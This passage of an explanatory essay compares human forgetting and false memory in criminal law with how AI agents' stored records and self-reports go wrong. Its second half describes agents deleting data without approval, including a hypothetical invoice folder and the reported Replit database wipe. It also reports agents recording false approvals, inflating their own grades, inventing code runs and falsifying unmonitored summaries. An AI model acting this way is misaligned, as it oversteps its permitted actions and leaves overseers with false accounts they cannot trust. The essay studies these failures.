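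All these factors suit a defendant who knows that he has forgotten. Wilson could tell his lawyer that he remembered nothing about that evening, and the lawyer could look for evidence elsewhere. Anna would seem more competent than Wilson because she would talk fluently about the even split, but she might be less able to defend herself. Her lawyer might build a defence on that account and never look for evidence that would help her, such as something that explained why she kept $700.

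### How many offenders claim amnesia, and how many are faking?

The fear of fakers in *Podola* matters because claims of amnesia are common and hard to test. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, estimates that 20 to 30% of violent offenders say they can't remember their crimes. In one study, 16 of 51 people convicted of homicide said this, as did 60 of 207 people serving life sentences in another. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* gives a much wider range for homicide, from 10 to 70% depending on the study. These are all rates of claimed amnesia, and nobody knows how many of the claims are true.

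Some claims of amnesia for a crime are certainly genuine. Head injuries, some drugs and very heavy drinking can stop the brain from storing a memory. Researchers disagree about whether rage or horror can also cause amnesia. Mangiulli, Lanciano and colleagues (2019) describe both views in *Do reminders of the crime reverse the memory-undermining effect of simulating amnesia?* Some researchers think that an offender who acted in a rage can't retrieve the memory once he is calm. Others think this improbable, because people tend to remember their own actions well. Jelicic also doubts it, and adds that strong emotion usually improves memory. For example, the passengers of a plane that nearly ditched in the Atlantic remembered it in excellent detail years later.

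Experts can also be fooled by faked amnesia. Rudolf Hess, a leading Nazi, claimed at the Nuremberg trials to remember nothing of his political career. All the psychiatrists who examined him believed him before he announced that he had faked the amnesia. Real amnesia tends to have a blurred start and finish and a few surviving "islands" of memory, so a total blank with a sharp start and finish looks suspicious. But many offenders have had head injuries and know what real memory loss is like, which may help them fake it.

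One test uses questions that only the culprit and the police could answer. Jelicic describes Randy, who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend to death. Psychologists gave him 20 questions about the killing, each with two equally plausible answers. Someone with real amnesia should get about half right by guessing. Randy got 14 wrong, which suggests that he knew the answers and was avoiding them. The chance of doing at least that badly by guessing is:

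P(14 or more wrong) = [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058

Jelicic mistakenly concludes that there was less than a 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine. The 6% is how often a person with genuine amnesia would score this badly. To estimate the chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine, we would also need to know how common genuine amnesia is among people like him and how often fakers score this badly. Suppose that half of 200 such men are faking, and that 30 of the 100 fakers would get 14 or more wrong. About 6 of the 100 men with genuine amnesia would too, so amnesia would be genuine in 6 of the 36 men with such scores, or 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how far off the 6% could be. There was other evidence against Randy, who had taken no alcohol or drugs and reported no islands of memory. The court didn't believe him and sentenced him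 to 12 years.

Pretending to forget a crime can also damage the real memory of it. The review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes an experiment in which participants imagined committing a crime they had read about. Some then pretended to have forgotten it. A week later, when everyone had to answer honestly, the pretenders remembered fewer details than the others. Forgetting details of a story is very different from forgetting a killing, but an offender who lies about his memory could also lose some of it.

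Surveys of Norwegians suggest that many people believe murderers who claim amnesia. When researchers asked 1,000 members of the public whether such murderers are telling the truth, 39% said they were. The figure was similar among psychologists (38% of 857) and among psychiatrists and psychologists who had served as expert witnesses (39% of 117). But the question didn't measure blame, and someone could believe a murderer who says he has forgotten and still blame him just as much.

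### Sentence

Amnesia can affect a sentence by affecting whether an offender shows remorse. Judges may be lenient with offenders who show it, and the prosecutor in Zientarski's case wanted his lack of remorse to count against him. *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?*, a paper on remorse and sentencing, argues that witnesses can convince an offender that he did the act without convincing him that he was to blame, because blame often depends on what he intended. For example, a man who watches a video of himself hitting a stranger may not be able to tell whether he thought he was defending himself. If he can't recall his intentions, his hesitation to admit blame is weak evidence that he doesn't care.

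Birch would go much further and apply his memory requirement in sentencing. A judge who rejects that requirement could still show mercy for McDougal's reasons. Either way, a judge would first have to decide whether the offender had really forgotten.

### Madison and fitness for execution

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and was sentenced to death. After several strokes, he was diagnosed with vascular dementia and said he could no longer remember the killing. The US Supreme Court had already held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars states from executing prisoners who can't rationally understand the reason for their execution.

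The U.S. Supreme Court answered two remaining questions in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019). First, the Eighth Amendment doesn't bar a state from executing a prisoner merely because he has forgotten his crime. Second, it can protect a prisoner with dementia as well as one with psychotic delusions, because the test is whether he understands why the state wants to execute him, whatever his illness. The Court didn't decide whether Madison understood. Five justices sent the case back to Alabama because the state court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions count. The three dissenters objected mainly that Madison's lawyers had switched questions after the Court took the case.

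Justice Elena Kagan argues for the first answer much as Leibniz did. Nobody alive remembers the American Civil War, but people can still understand it. If your mother tells you that your school sent you home on your first day for hitting a classmate, you can follow the story without remembering it. Similarly, a person who learns that he killed someone during a blackout can see why the state would want to punish him.

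Kagan's opinion still allows memory loss to matter in combination with other problems. A prisoner who forgets everything within minutes will also forget each explanation of his sentence, and may never understand it for long.

It doesn't discuss a prisoner who believes he is innocent because of a false memory. Suppose he sincerely remembers being at home on the night of the murder but has no other impairment. Like a prisoner who really is innocent, he will think the state is making a terrible mistake, but he can still understand that it wants to execute him because a jury found him guilty of murder. By the Court's reasoning, then, his false memory probably wouldn't prevent his execution. It might if it were part of a wider delusion, for instance that there had never been a trial.

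### Remembering a crime that never happened

People can also come to remember crimes they didn't commit. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) tried to produce such memories. According to *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review of research on implanted memories, they interviewed 60 students three times, about a week apart, about one real and one invented event from when the students were 11 to 14. For some students, the invented event was a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon that had brought them into contact with the police. The interviewers claimed to have information about it, applied social pressure, left long silences and asked the students to picture the scene. Shaw and Porter classified 70% of the students in the crime group as having a false memory of the crime by the third interview.

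The British Psychological Society reported that two researchers who check published statistics had found numerical errors in the paper, which Shaw attributed to rounding and spreadsheet mistakes. The errors didn't change the main result. A more serious criticism concerns what Shaw and Porter counted as a memory. In *De-constructing rich false memories of committing crime*, Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017) separated students who seemed to remember the crime from those who had only come to believe it happened, and found a much lower rate of false memories. The Association for Psychological Science puts the typical rate in similar studies at about 22%.

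A student who says "I suppose I must have hit her, and it was probably after school" has a false belief, but she has a false memory only if she seems to remember hitting the girl. The difference matters when trying to correct the error. In *Unringing the bell*, 68% of participants had a false memory or belief about an invented childhood event by the end of the procedure. After the researchers explained what they had done, that fell to 14%, and to 12% three days later. Participants no longer believed almost all of the memories that remained.

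For a suspect, though, a false belief may be enough for a false confession. In April 1993, Gary Gauger found his father's body in Illinois and called for help. Paramedics and police then found his mother dead in a trailer nearby. Gauger told the police he had been asleep when his parents died. They questioned him for 21 hours and falsely told him they had found bloody clothes in his bedroom and a bloody knife in his pocket. By his own account, he had no memory of killing anyone, but he began to think he might have done it in a blackout, and he described how he would have done it. Prosecutors treated this description as a confession. He spent nearly two years in prison, including nine months on death row, before his release and exoneration.

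Gauger's reasoning was understandable, because he assumed that the police were telling the truth about the knife, and a blackout was one of the few ways to reconcile the knife with his memory of being asleep. Anna can check her inbox when her colleague tells her about the $700, but Gauger had only the officers' word. Leibniz's point that others can tell us what we did holds only if they are honest and right.

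Other people cannot easily spot someone's false memory either. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) showed 124 people videos of participants describing true and false memories. The viewers identified the false memories of committing a crime 53% of the time, no better than chance.

### Does legal practice show what people deserve?

The fitness rulings show very little about what defendants deserve, because the judges were mostly deciding whether a fair trial was possible. Even Fahy, who thought that no court could fairly try Wilson, wrote that Wilson's injuries would not relieve him of responsibility if a fair trial were possible. The UK government explains that in England a jury can still decide whether an unfit defendant "did the act", although it doesn't convict him.

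The public seems to make a similar distinction. The Uehiro Centre post on punishment and memory begins with Lord Janner, a British politician with dementia. In 2015, prosecutors decided he wasn't fit to stand trial for 22 alleged sex offences, and the outcry apparently led them to review the decision. Those who protested evidently didn't think his condition settled the matter. Some may have thought he still deserved punishment, while others may just have wanted a court to hear his accusers.

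Leventhal came closer to a moral claim. He saw no important difference between Wilson and a man too drunk to remember his crime, and thought that either could "rightly be held to account" if the evidence was clear. Kagan wrote that "[m]oral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment". Both judges were deciding real cases, and their considered views count against the idea that everyone finds it obviously unjust to punish an offender who has forgotten the crime.

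These rulings don't refute Birch, who could say that the judges are wrong. A punishment can also be constitutional but undeserved, since the Eighth Amendment prohibits only cruel and unusual punishments. Prisoners who don't understand why they are to die may still deserve execution, even though the Constitution forbids it. The Court spares them partly because executing them would have no retributive value, but a person can deserve a punishment that would be pointless to inflict on him now.

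## How do AI agents' stored records of their behaviour become wrong?

AI agents' stored records mostly become wrong when a language model summarises, grades or draws a lesson from what the agent did. Later sessions rely on the result. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or sending emails. Experiments from 2026 have produced such errors in many models, but there is little sign that the errors protect the agent's image, as Anna's false memory may protect hers.

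### What an agent keeps between sessions

A session is one run of an agent, such as an afternoon's work on a company's files. Information about it could be in four places:

- **Weights** are the numbers inside the model that training adjusted. In most agents they stay fixed while the agent works, so the session leaves no trace in them.
- **Context** is the text the model can process at one time, such as its instructions and recent messages. It has a size limit, and a new session starts without it.
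- **Agent memory** is text or data that the agent writes, revises and reads back in later work.
- **Execution logs** are records of the agent's actions that the surrounding software makes automatically, without the model composing them.

An execution log is the counterpart of Anna's payment record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a log format that includes session and model identifiers, the prompts, the agent's replies, and anything the session produced, such as a code change. It also warns that a session log doesn't by itself show the outcome. For instance, a log could show that an agent sent a payment without showing that the payment was correct.

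Agents may need memory even within a session, because long tasks fill the context. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far, the software drops most of the earlier text, and the agent continues from the summary.

### Reading and writing memory

In a survey, Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the process with two formulas:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

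M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

The first formula gives the agent's action, a_t, at step t. The agent has current goals, g_t, and receives an input, x_t, such as a user's message. The operation R retrieves what seems relevant to that input from the memory, M_t. The policy, π, is usually a language model with some instructions, and it turns the input, the retrieved memory and the goals into an action.

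The second formula gives the memory after that step, M_{t+1}. The operation U updates the old memory using the input, the action, the feedback from the environment (o_t, such as an error message) and any signal of success or failure (r_t, such as a score). Besides adding entries, U may summarise old ones, merge them, settle contradictions between them or delete them.

The agent acts on what R retrieves, whether or not it is true. Because each memory depends on the one before, an error can pass from one version to the next. In Bensusan's formula for human memory, each recollection likewise becomes material for later ones.

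### The deleted folder

Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy a shared drive and to get her approval before deleting anything. The agent deletes a folder of old invoices without asking. At the end of the session, it writes a summary for later use that includes the line "Invoices folder deleted after approval." A week later, an accountant can't find the invoices and asks the agent what happened. In this new session, the agent reads the summary and replies that it deleted the folder after getting approval.

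If we treat each session as one step, the formulas show where the error enters:

| What happens | Part of the formulas | Is the record right? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the folder without asking | a₁ | Yes. The log shows a deletion and no request for approval |
| It writes "deleted after approval" | U, which produces M₂ | No. The error enters here |
| The next session retrieves that line | R(M₂, x₂) | No. R retrieves the line correctly, but the line is false |
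| The agent repeats the claim to the accountant | a₂ | No. The accountant now has the false version too |
| It adds its answer to its memory | U, which produces M₃ | No. Two entries now support the false claim |

The agent was wrong to break the rule by deleting the folder, but the deletion did not itself make the record inaccurate. The record would have been accurate if the agent had written "deleted without approval".

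The error persists because nothing the later session uses contradicts it. The original context is gone and the weights never contained the event. The log does contain it, but the agent won't consult the log unless someone has set it up to. The accountant can't jog the agent's memory the way Anna's colleague might jog hers by mentioning the $300. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) also stress in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that agents' errors often arise inside the agent and spread over several steps, which makes them harder to spot than a single wrong answer.

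A model might write the false line because approval normally comes before a deletion, so it fills in what usually happens. Or it may combine "approval required" and "folder deleted" into one phrase. Neither explanation assumes that the model is trying to look obedient. Outsiders can also plant false records in an agent's memory, but most of the errors in the experiments below arise without an attacker.

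### What summaries add and leave out

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the folder case. Each task came with a list of what the agent was permitted to do and a log of events. An AI system checked the agent's summaries against both and flagged a small share for containing a permission or requirement that these records contradicted. In one example, the agent turned a rejection into a requirement to get approval, although no such requirement existed.

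The researchers then neutralised the false statements and replayed the tasks. Agents took the corresponding actions less often in every main set of replays, but the drop was not statistically significant in any single set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these errors occur than that they change what agents do.

Summaries can also lead an agent to break a rule by leaving the rule out. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to delete any until the user approved. The agent followed this instruction until compaction. In one run, the summary omitted the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. Unlike in the folder case, the record went wrong before the agent broke the rule.

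*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The first summary left out about one of the three rules, and later summaries left out more, though results varied a lot between models.

A summary has to leave most things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. It is difficult to keep the details that will matter later. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's live database directly. It may survive the first summary, but because it rarely comes up, it could be gone by the third.

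### Repeated rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effects of repeated consolidation, in which a model rewrites records of past attempts as general lessons. One test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without any memory. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles.

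When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. It had the same solutions to learn from, so the step-by-step rewriting seems to have caused the decline. Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, but the researchers also ran a 33-puzzle version ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds.

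Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons. Its accuracy was 43.2% if it could edit old lessons, but 64.0% if it could only add and delete them. When it could only add lessons, hiding the old ones while it wrote raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons also shape new ones. The model was most accurate, at 76.6%, when it used the raw records instead of lessons.

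More capable agents had the same problem. In a further test, the researchers let agents inspect, revise and delete their memories as they liked:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then got worse, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up better than it would have been with no memory.

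These lessons were about how to solve puzzles, not what the agent had done, so they are indirect evidence about the folder case. They do suggest keeping the raw record as well as the summary, and *After the Fix* (2026) gives some support for this. In one of its settings, agents completed 40 of 100 tasks when given a summary of earlier work, and 52 when also given the recorded actions. Agents that started afresh completed 47, so the benefit of having both the summary and the actions over having no record was small and uncertain.

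### How one false record becomes many

In the folder case, the agent reads a false record and then writes another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They gave an agent ten records of a figure for an invented company. In the main version, nine of the ten had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight records picked at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. It couldn't delete anything, and nobody told it the true figure or warned it about errors.

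In 220 runs with five small models, 173 stores ended up more than about 51% false, 39 ended up less than about 31% false, and eight finished in between. Most stores therefore either stayed mainly false or largely recovered, so an average over all the runs would describe very few of them.

A model's tendency to copy false records largely explains which way its stores go. Suppose a store has n records, a share f of them is false, and the model gives a false answer with probability γ. The expected change in f at the next step is then roughly:

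(γ − f) / n

If half of 20 records are false and the model gives a false answer 70% of the time, the false share rises by about (0.7 − 0.5) / 20, or one percentage point. This increase then leads to further increases, since γ, the rate of false answers, tends to rise as the model retrieves more false records. But the formula gives only the average direction of the next step, and chance in the first few steps can determine how a run ends.

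Even a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended all 20 of its runs with mostly false records in its store. Models did somewhat better on subjects they knew. In a version of the test that used real facts, when every retrieved record was false, models copied the error about 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Records of an agent's own conduct are probably more like the little-known facts, because a model's weights contain nothing about, for example, whether a manager approved a deletion last week.

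Having the software accept a new record only if it agreed with the majority, an apparent safeguard, made the stores worse. They became about 99% false because the majority was false to begin with. Adding verified records worked better, and adding them early worked better than adding the same number late. This is a reason to correct the line about the invoices before other sessions rely on it.

These results don't show how often real agents' memories go wrong, because Chen and colleagues planted the first false records and, in most runs, records were picked at random. Many real systems instead retrieve records by their similarity to the question. Switching to that method changed the share of runs that ended with mostly false records by 50 percentage points in one condition.

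### Wrong lessons about what happened

An agent can also record its actions correctly but misjudge why they failed. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents doing tasks in a simulated household described in text. The agents wrote a note about each failure and read it before trying again. An agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo failed at least once on 50 tasks, and on 16 of them it kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions.

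Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation", though it is debatable whether a model's account can be sincere. When they erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks at the first attempt instead of needing seven or eight trials. It still failed the other 14, so the false notes were not its only problem. The model is also old, but a later one, GPT-4o mini, solved no more than two of the tasks even though it always named the right object. When software extracted the failed actions from the log, so that the agent didn't have to diagnose itself, the share of notes with the right object rose from zero to 86%.

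A sound decision that fails by chance can lead to a bad lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented jobs, such as sending invoices. Each job had two tools, one that had worked in 80 to 93% of its past runs and another that had worked in 50 to 70%. A model read about a run in which an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool but the tool had failed, and wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model, given both the lesson and the full record of past runs, then chose a tool for the next run.

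The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading that lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. In half of the jobs, the record didn't state whether failures were independent, so a failure could be evidence that the better tool had developed a fault. Most of the effect came from those jobs, but a smaller effect remained in jobs where the record ruled out such a fault. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. When the instructions for writing lessons were changed to cover both successes and failures and to allow the answer that nothing needed to change, models chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time.

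A lesson can also be right about one case but too broad for others. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, had agents write free-form lessons after finishing a task and tested each lesson on other tasks. The lessons often helped with similar tasks, but they could do harm on tasks that only looked similar or that the agent could already solve. Vaguer lessons did more harm. In the folder case, "the manager approves deletions of old files" would be too broad, even if she had approved one such deletion.

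Tang and colleagues propose treating each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies and what it should improve. The system then tests the lesson and stores it only if it helps where it should, still works on cases chosen to make it fail, and doesn't worsen performance on tasks the agent could already do. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons proved harmful.

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" for a related problem, in which an agent applies a belief from past experience where it no longer holds. For example, an assistant whose stored conversations are mostly academic may take "X" for a mathematical symbol when the user means the social network. The stored conversations may all be accurate, so this isn't misremembering in the sense that applies to Anna.

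Their test, called FAME, asks how the model's processing changes when the situation does. It compares the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes before it produces an answer:

Δ(q′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

Here N is the number of stored examples, M₋ᵢ is the memory without example i, and qᵢ is the question from that example. q′ is a question about a changed situation, and h gives the hidden state. Δ(q′) is therefore the average shift that the new situation produces. If q′ mentions social media, the processing of "X" should shift towards the social network, and too small a shift suggests a false memory. In other cases, the belief should stay the same, and a large shift suggests a false memory.

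Tran and colleagues report scores of 76.2% to 96.7% across their types of false memory. The score is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen case of false memory above a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. But the test can't show whether the manager approved the deletion, because that depends on what happened, not on how the model processes the record.

### Do the errors make the agent look better?

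Like agents, people compress what happened, fill gaps with what usually happens, and build later recollections on earlier ones. But a person rebuilds a memory each time she recalls it, while an agent's stored text stays the same until something rewrites it. Someone who has kept the agent's log and the old versions of its memory can therefore often find the step that introduced an error, which is rarely possible with a person like Anna.

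The other difference concerns motive. Most of the errors above are failures of summary or inference that don't make the agent look better, such as forgetting a rule about emails or confusing a mug with a tomato. Nakayashiki's results even point away from self-flattery. A self-flattering agent would blame a chance failure on bad luck, but these models tended to write lessons that led away from a good decision. They also didn't take much credit for luck. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the lessons made almost no difference to the next choice.

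The closest thing to a flattering error is an agent recording its own wrong answers as correct. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and store the grades for later use. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4 mini 54%. An agent that later reads one of these mistaken grades will trust the wrong answer.

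These records make the agent look better than it was, but that alone doesn't show that the models favour themselves, because a wrong answer can only be misgraded upwards. More tellingly, when GPT-5.4 graded Haiku's answers, it tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku, although the answers weren't its own, probably because both models found the same falsehoods plausible. Correcting the stored grades with a checker that looked up outside evidence raised their correlation with the truth from 0.22 to 0.81, whereas GPT-5.4's corrections raised it only to 0.32.

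Models may still be partly favouring themselves, since Asadolahi and colleagues cite earlier findings that models acting as judges prefer their own output. A direct test would be to have a model grade the same wrong answers twice, once labelled as its own and once as another model's. This would resemble the experiment in which Carlson and colleagues had people copy someone else's stingy decisions. In the folder case, a second agent could read the first one's log. If it also wrote "deleted after approval", we would not need to suppose that the first was protecting its image.

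Agents may also falsify their records on purpose. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* cites a test in which a misaligned coding agent, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, could make up facts in its summaries because nobody was monitoring them. If the agent does this to mislead, it is closer to lying than to misremembering, though a later session may repeat the summary without meaning to mislead anyone.

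## Do AI systems report their past actions and reasons accurately?

AI systems sometimes claim to have done things they never did, even when they have access to the correct record. In developers' own tests, some newer models do this less often than older ones. It is harder to check what AI systems say about their reasons, and there is only limited evidence that a model can access the internal states that led to its actions.

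### A wrong record or a wrong report

In the folder case, a false summary led the agent to tell the accountant that it had approval. If the accountant had asked during the original session, the agent's context would still have contained the manager's rule and the deletion command, with no request for approval between them. If the agent had still claimed to have approval, its report would have been false even though its record was accurate.

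Correcting the summary would fix only the first problem. To find out which problem an agent has, an investigator needs to know both what it did and what was in its context when it answered. She can then show it the log and ask again. If it now says that it had no approval, the false summary probably caused the earlier claim. If it still claims that it had approval, it is failing to use a correct record.

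Sometimes an agent has no relevant record. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some systems delete it before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model has only the answer to work from. It can admit that it has no record of its reasoning or make up an explanation.

### Misremembering, confabulating and lying

People describe false reports by AI systems with all three of these words, but each makes a different claim about the system.

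If an AI agent misremembers, its report is false because it relies on a false record. In people, misremembering also involves sincerely seeming to remember, and it is unclear whether a model can do that. But we can test whether a false record caused the report by correcting the record. Suppose an agent's log contains the false line "deleted after approval". If we change it to "deleted without approval" and the agent's answer changes to match, the false line caused the false report.

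An agent that confabulates gives an account of its behaviour based on neither a record nor whatever actually produced that behaviour, but it isn't hiding anything. We would expect such accounts to vary for no good reason, so that ten fresh copies of the agent might read the same log and give five different reasons for the deletion. We would also expect the agent to explain things it never did just as fluently as its real actions, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

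A lying agent has the right information and contradicts it to mislead someone. A false report doesn't prove that the agent lied, even if the right record was available, because the agent might have overlooked the record. Better evidence would be a pattern in which the agent answers falsely when the truth would count against it and truthfully otherwise.

Evidence could also come from inside the model. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes researchers studying the model's internal computations while it did things it wasn't supposed to do. They regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment, even when its written reasoning mentioned neither. This suggests the model registered that it was breaking a rule. To show that it later lied about this, researchers would need to find similar representations while it gave the false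 report.

The distinction matters for attempts to make models honest. In a 2025 post on honesty and lie detection, Anthropic imagines a "truth serum" that makes a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. The serum would stop an agent from lying about the invoices, but an agent that had read the false summary would still repeat it.

### Two cases from 2025

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when users challenged it. In one conversation, it gave a user a large number that was supposed to be prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT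 and copied the results into its answer.

The laptop didn't exist, so o3 couldn't have forgotten how it used it. Transluce did point out that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier messages. This could explain why it couldn't accurately report how it found the number, but not why it invented a program instead of admitting that it didn't know. Transluce suggested that training may have contributed, for example by rewarding models for correct answers but not for admitting what they can't do. Confabulation seems to me the best description, since nobody showed that o3 represented the truth internally while denying it, though the tests don't rule out lying.

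The second case began in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (The Register, 2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database was live and that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

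In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin says the agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database, but that he later found he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent had deleted the data and called it unacceptable, but the account of the conversation comes from Lemkin.

The claim about the database versions was a false report of what the agent had done. It was a lie, as some press reports called it, only if the agent had information that the data was recoverable. The agent may have guessed, without checking, that deleted data was gone for good. In that case, it would be more like Retkoceri's old man who guessed the way to the station than the one who sent the traveller the wrong way for fun.

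The agent's later confession is also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as admitting that it "panicked" and ran database commands without permission. An execution log could confirm that it ran the commands, but not that it panicked. People who break something important at work often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could produce the same word regardless of what happened inside it.

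### What developers measured in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (first published September 2026) includes two tests of whether a model is honest about its own work.

The first test uses coding tasks and looks for misleading claims in the model's final message. These include false claims that it completed an action, checked the work, has certain tools, or is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. The second test gives the model a task that normally requires a search, but without a working search tool. OpenAI counts how often the final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

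The first test is closer to the o3 case because it checks for claims about actions the model never took. The second also detects when a model makes no false claim but leaves the user thinking it searched. In both, the model is reporting on work it has just done, so an old summary from another session is unlikely to have caused its errors.

The ratios show improvement but not how common the problem is. Misleading claims would be four times as frequent in Sol whether the rates were 40% and 10% or 0.4% and 0.1%. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the instructions it uses in its products to discourage deception. It doesn't expect the rates in the coding test to match those in ordinary use. It also warns that a model may recognise it is being tested, which limits what OpenAI's alignment results can show.

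Anthropic has also reported large reductions in Mythos Preview's misleading claims about its own actions and in its important omissions (*Section 4a*). A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports, which is usually harmless, but it wouldn't be if they left out an unapproved deletion.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises another part of the Mythos Preview card, reports results from MASK, a test of whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false. Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the earlier Opus 4.6. MASK tests lying in general, so a model could do well on it and still misreport its actions because it confused what it planned to do with what it did.

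Newer models don't improve in every respect. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. The answers may have been correct, but the model gave the user a false impression of its certainty. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

The developers tested their own models on different tasks, so we can't use the results to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. The tests also don't cover the newest models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

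### Can a model tell what it meant to say?

A log can show whether an agent deleted a folder, but usually not why. Models can get their reasons wrong even in simple cases. In an earlier study, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

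Models are sometimes more accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making choices. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing the choices they had made. They can't have inferred their reasons from their past behaviour, though this shows knowledge of a trained habit rather than memory of a particular decision.

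Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested something closer to memory for an intention. The experiment had three steps:

1. He showed a model a sentence and asked it for the word that came to mind.
2. He wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. He asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when someone asked the model to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

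v = h(bread) − (1/100) Σᵢ h(wᵢ)

Here h gives the activations for a word, and the wᵢ are the 100 comparison words. He added a multiple of v to the model's activations for the original sentence, before "bread" appeared as its reply. The text stayed the same, but the model now often accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. It also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

The model could have judged whether it meant the word by rereading the conversation and working out whether "bread" was a likely reply, or by checking what it had internally been preparing to say. Changing its earlier activations affected its judgment, which should not have happened if it had only reread the text. Lindsey therefore concludes that the model was using its earlier internal state.

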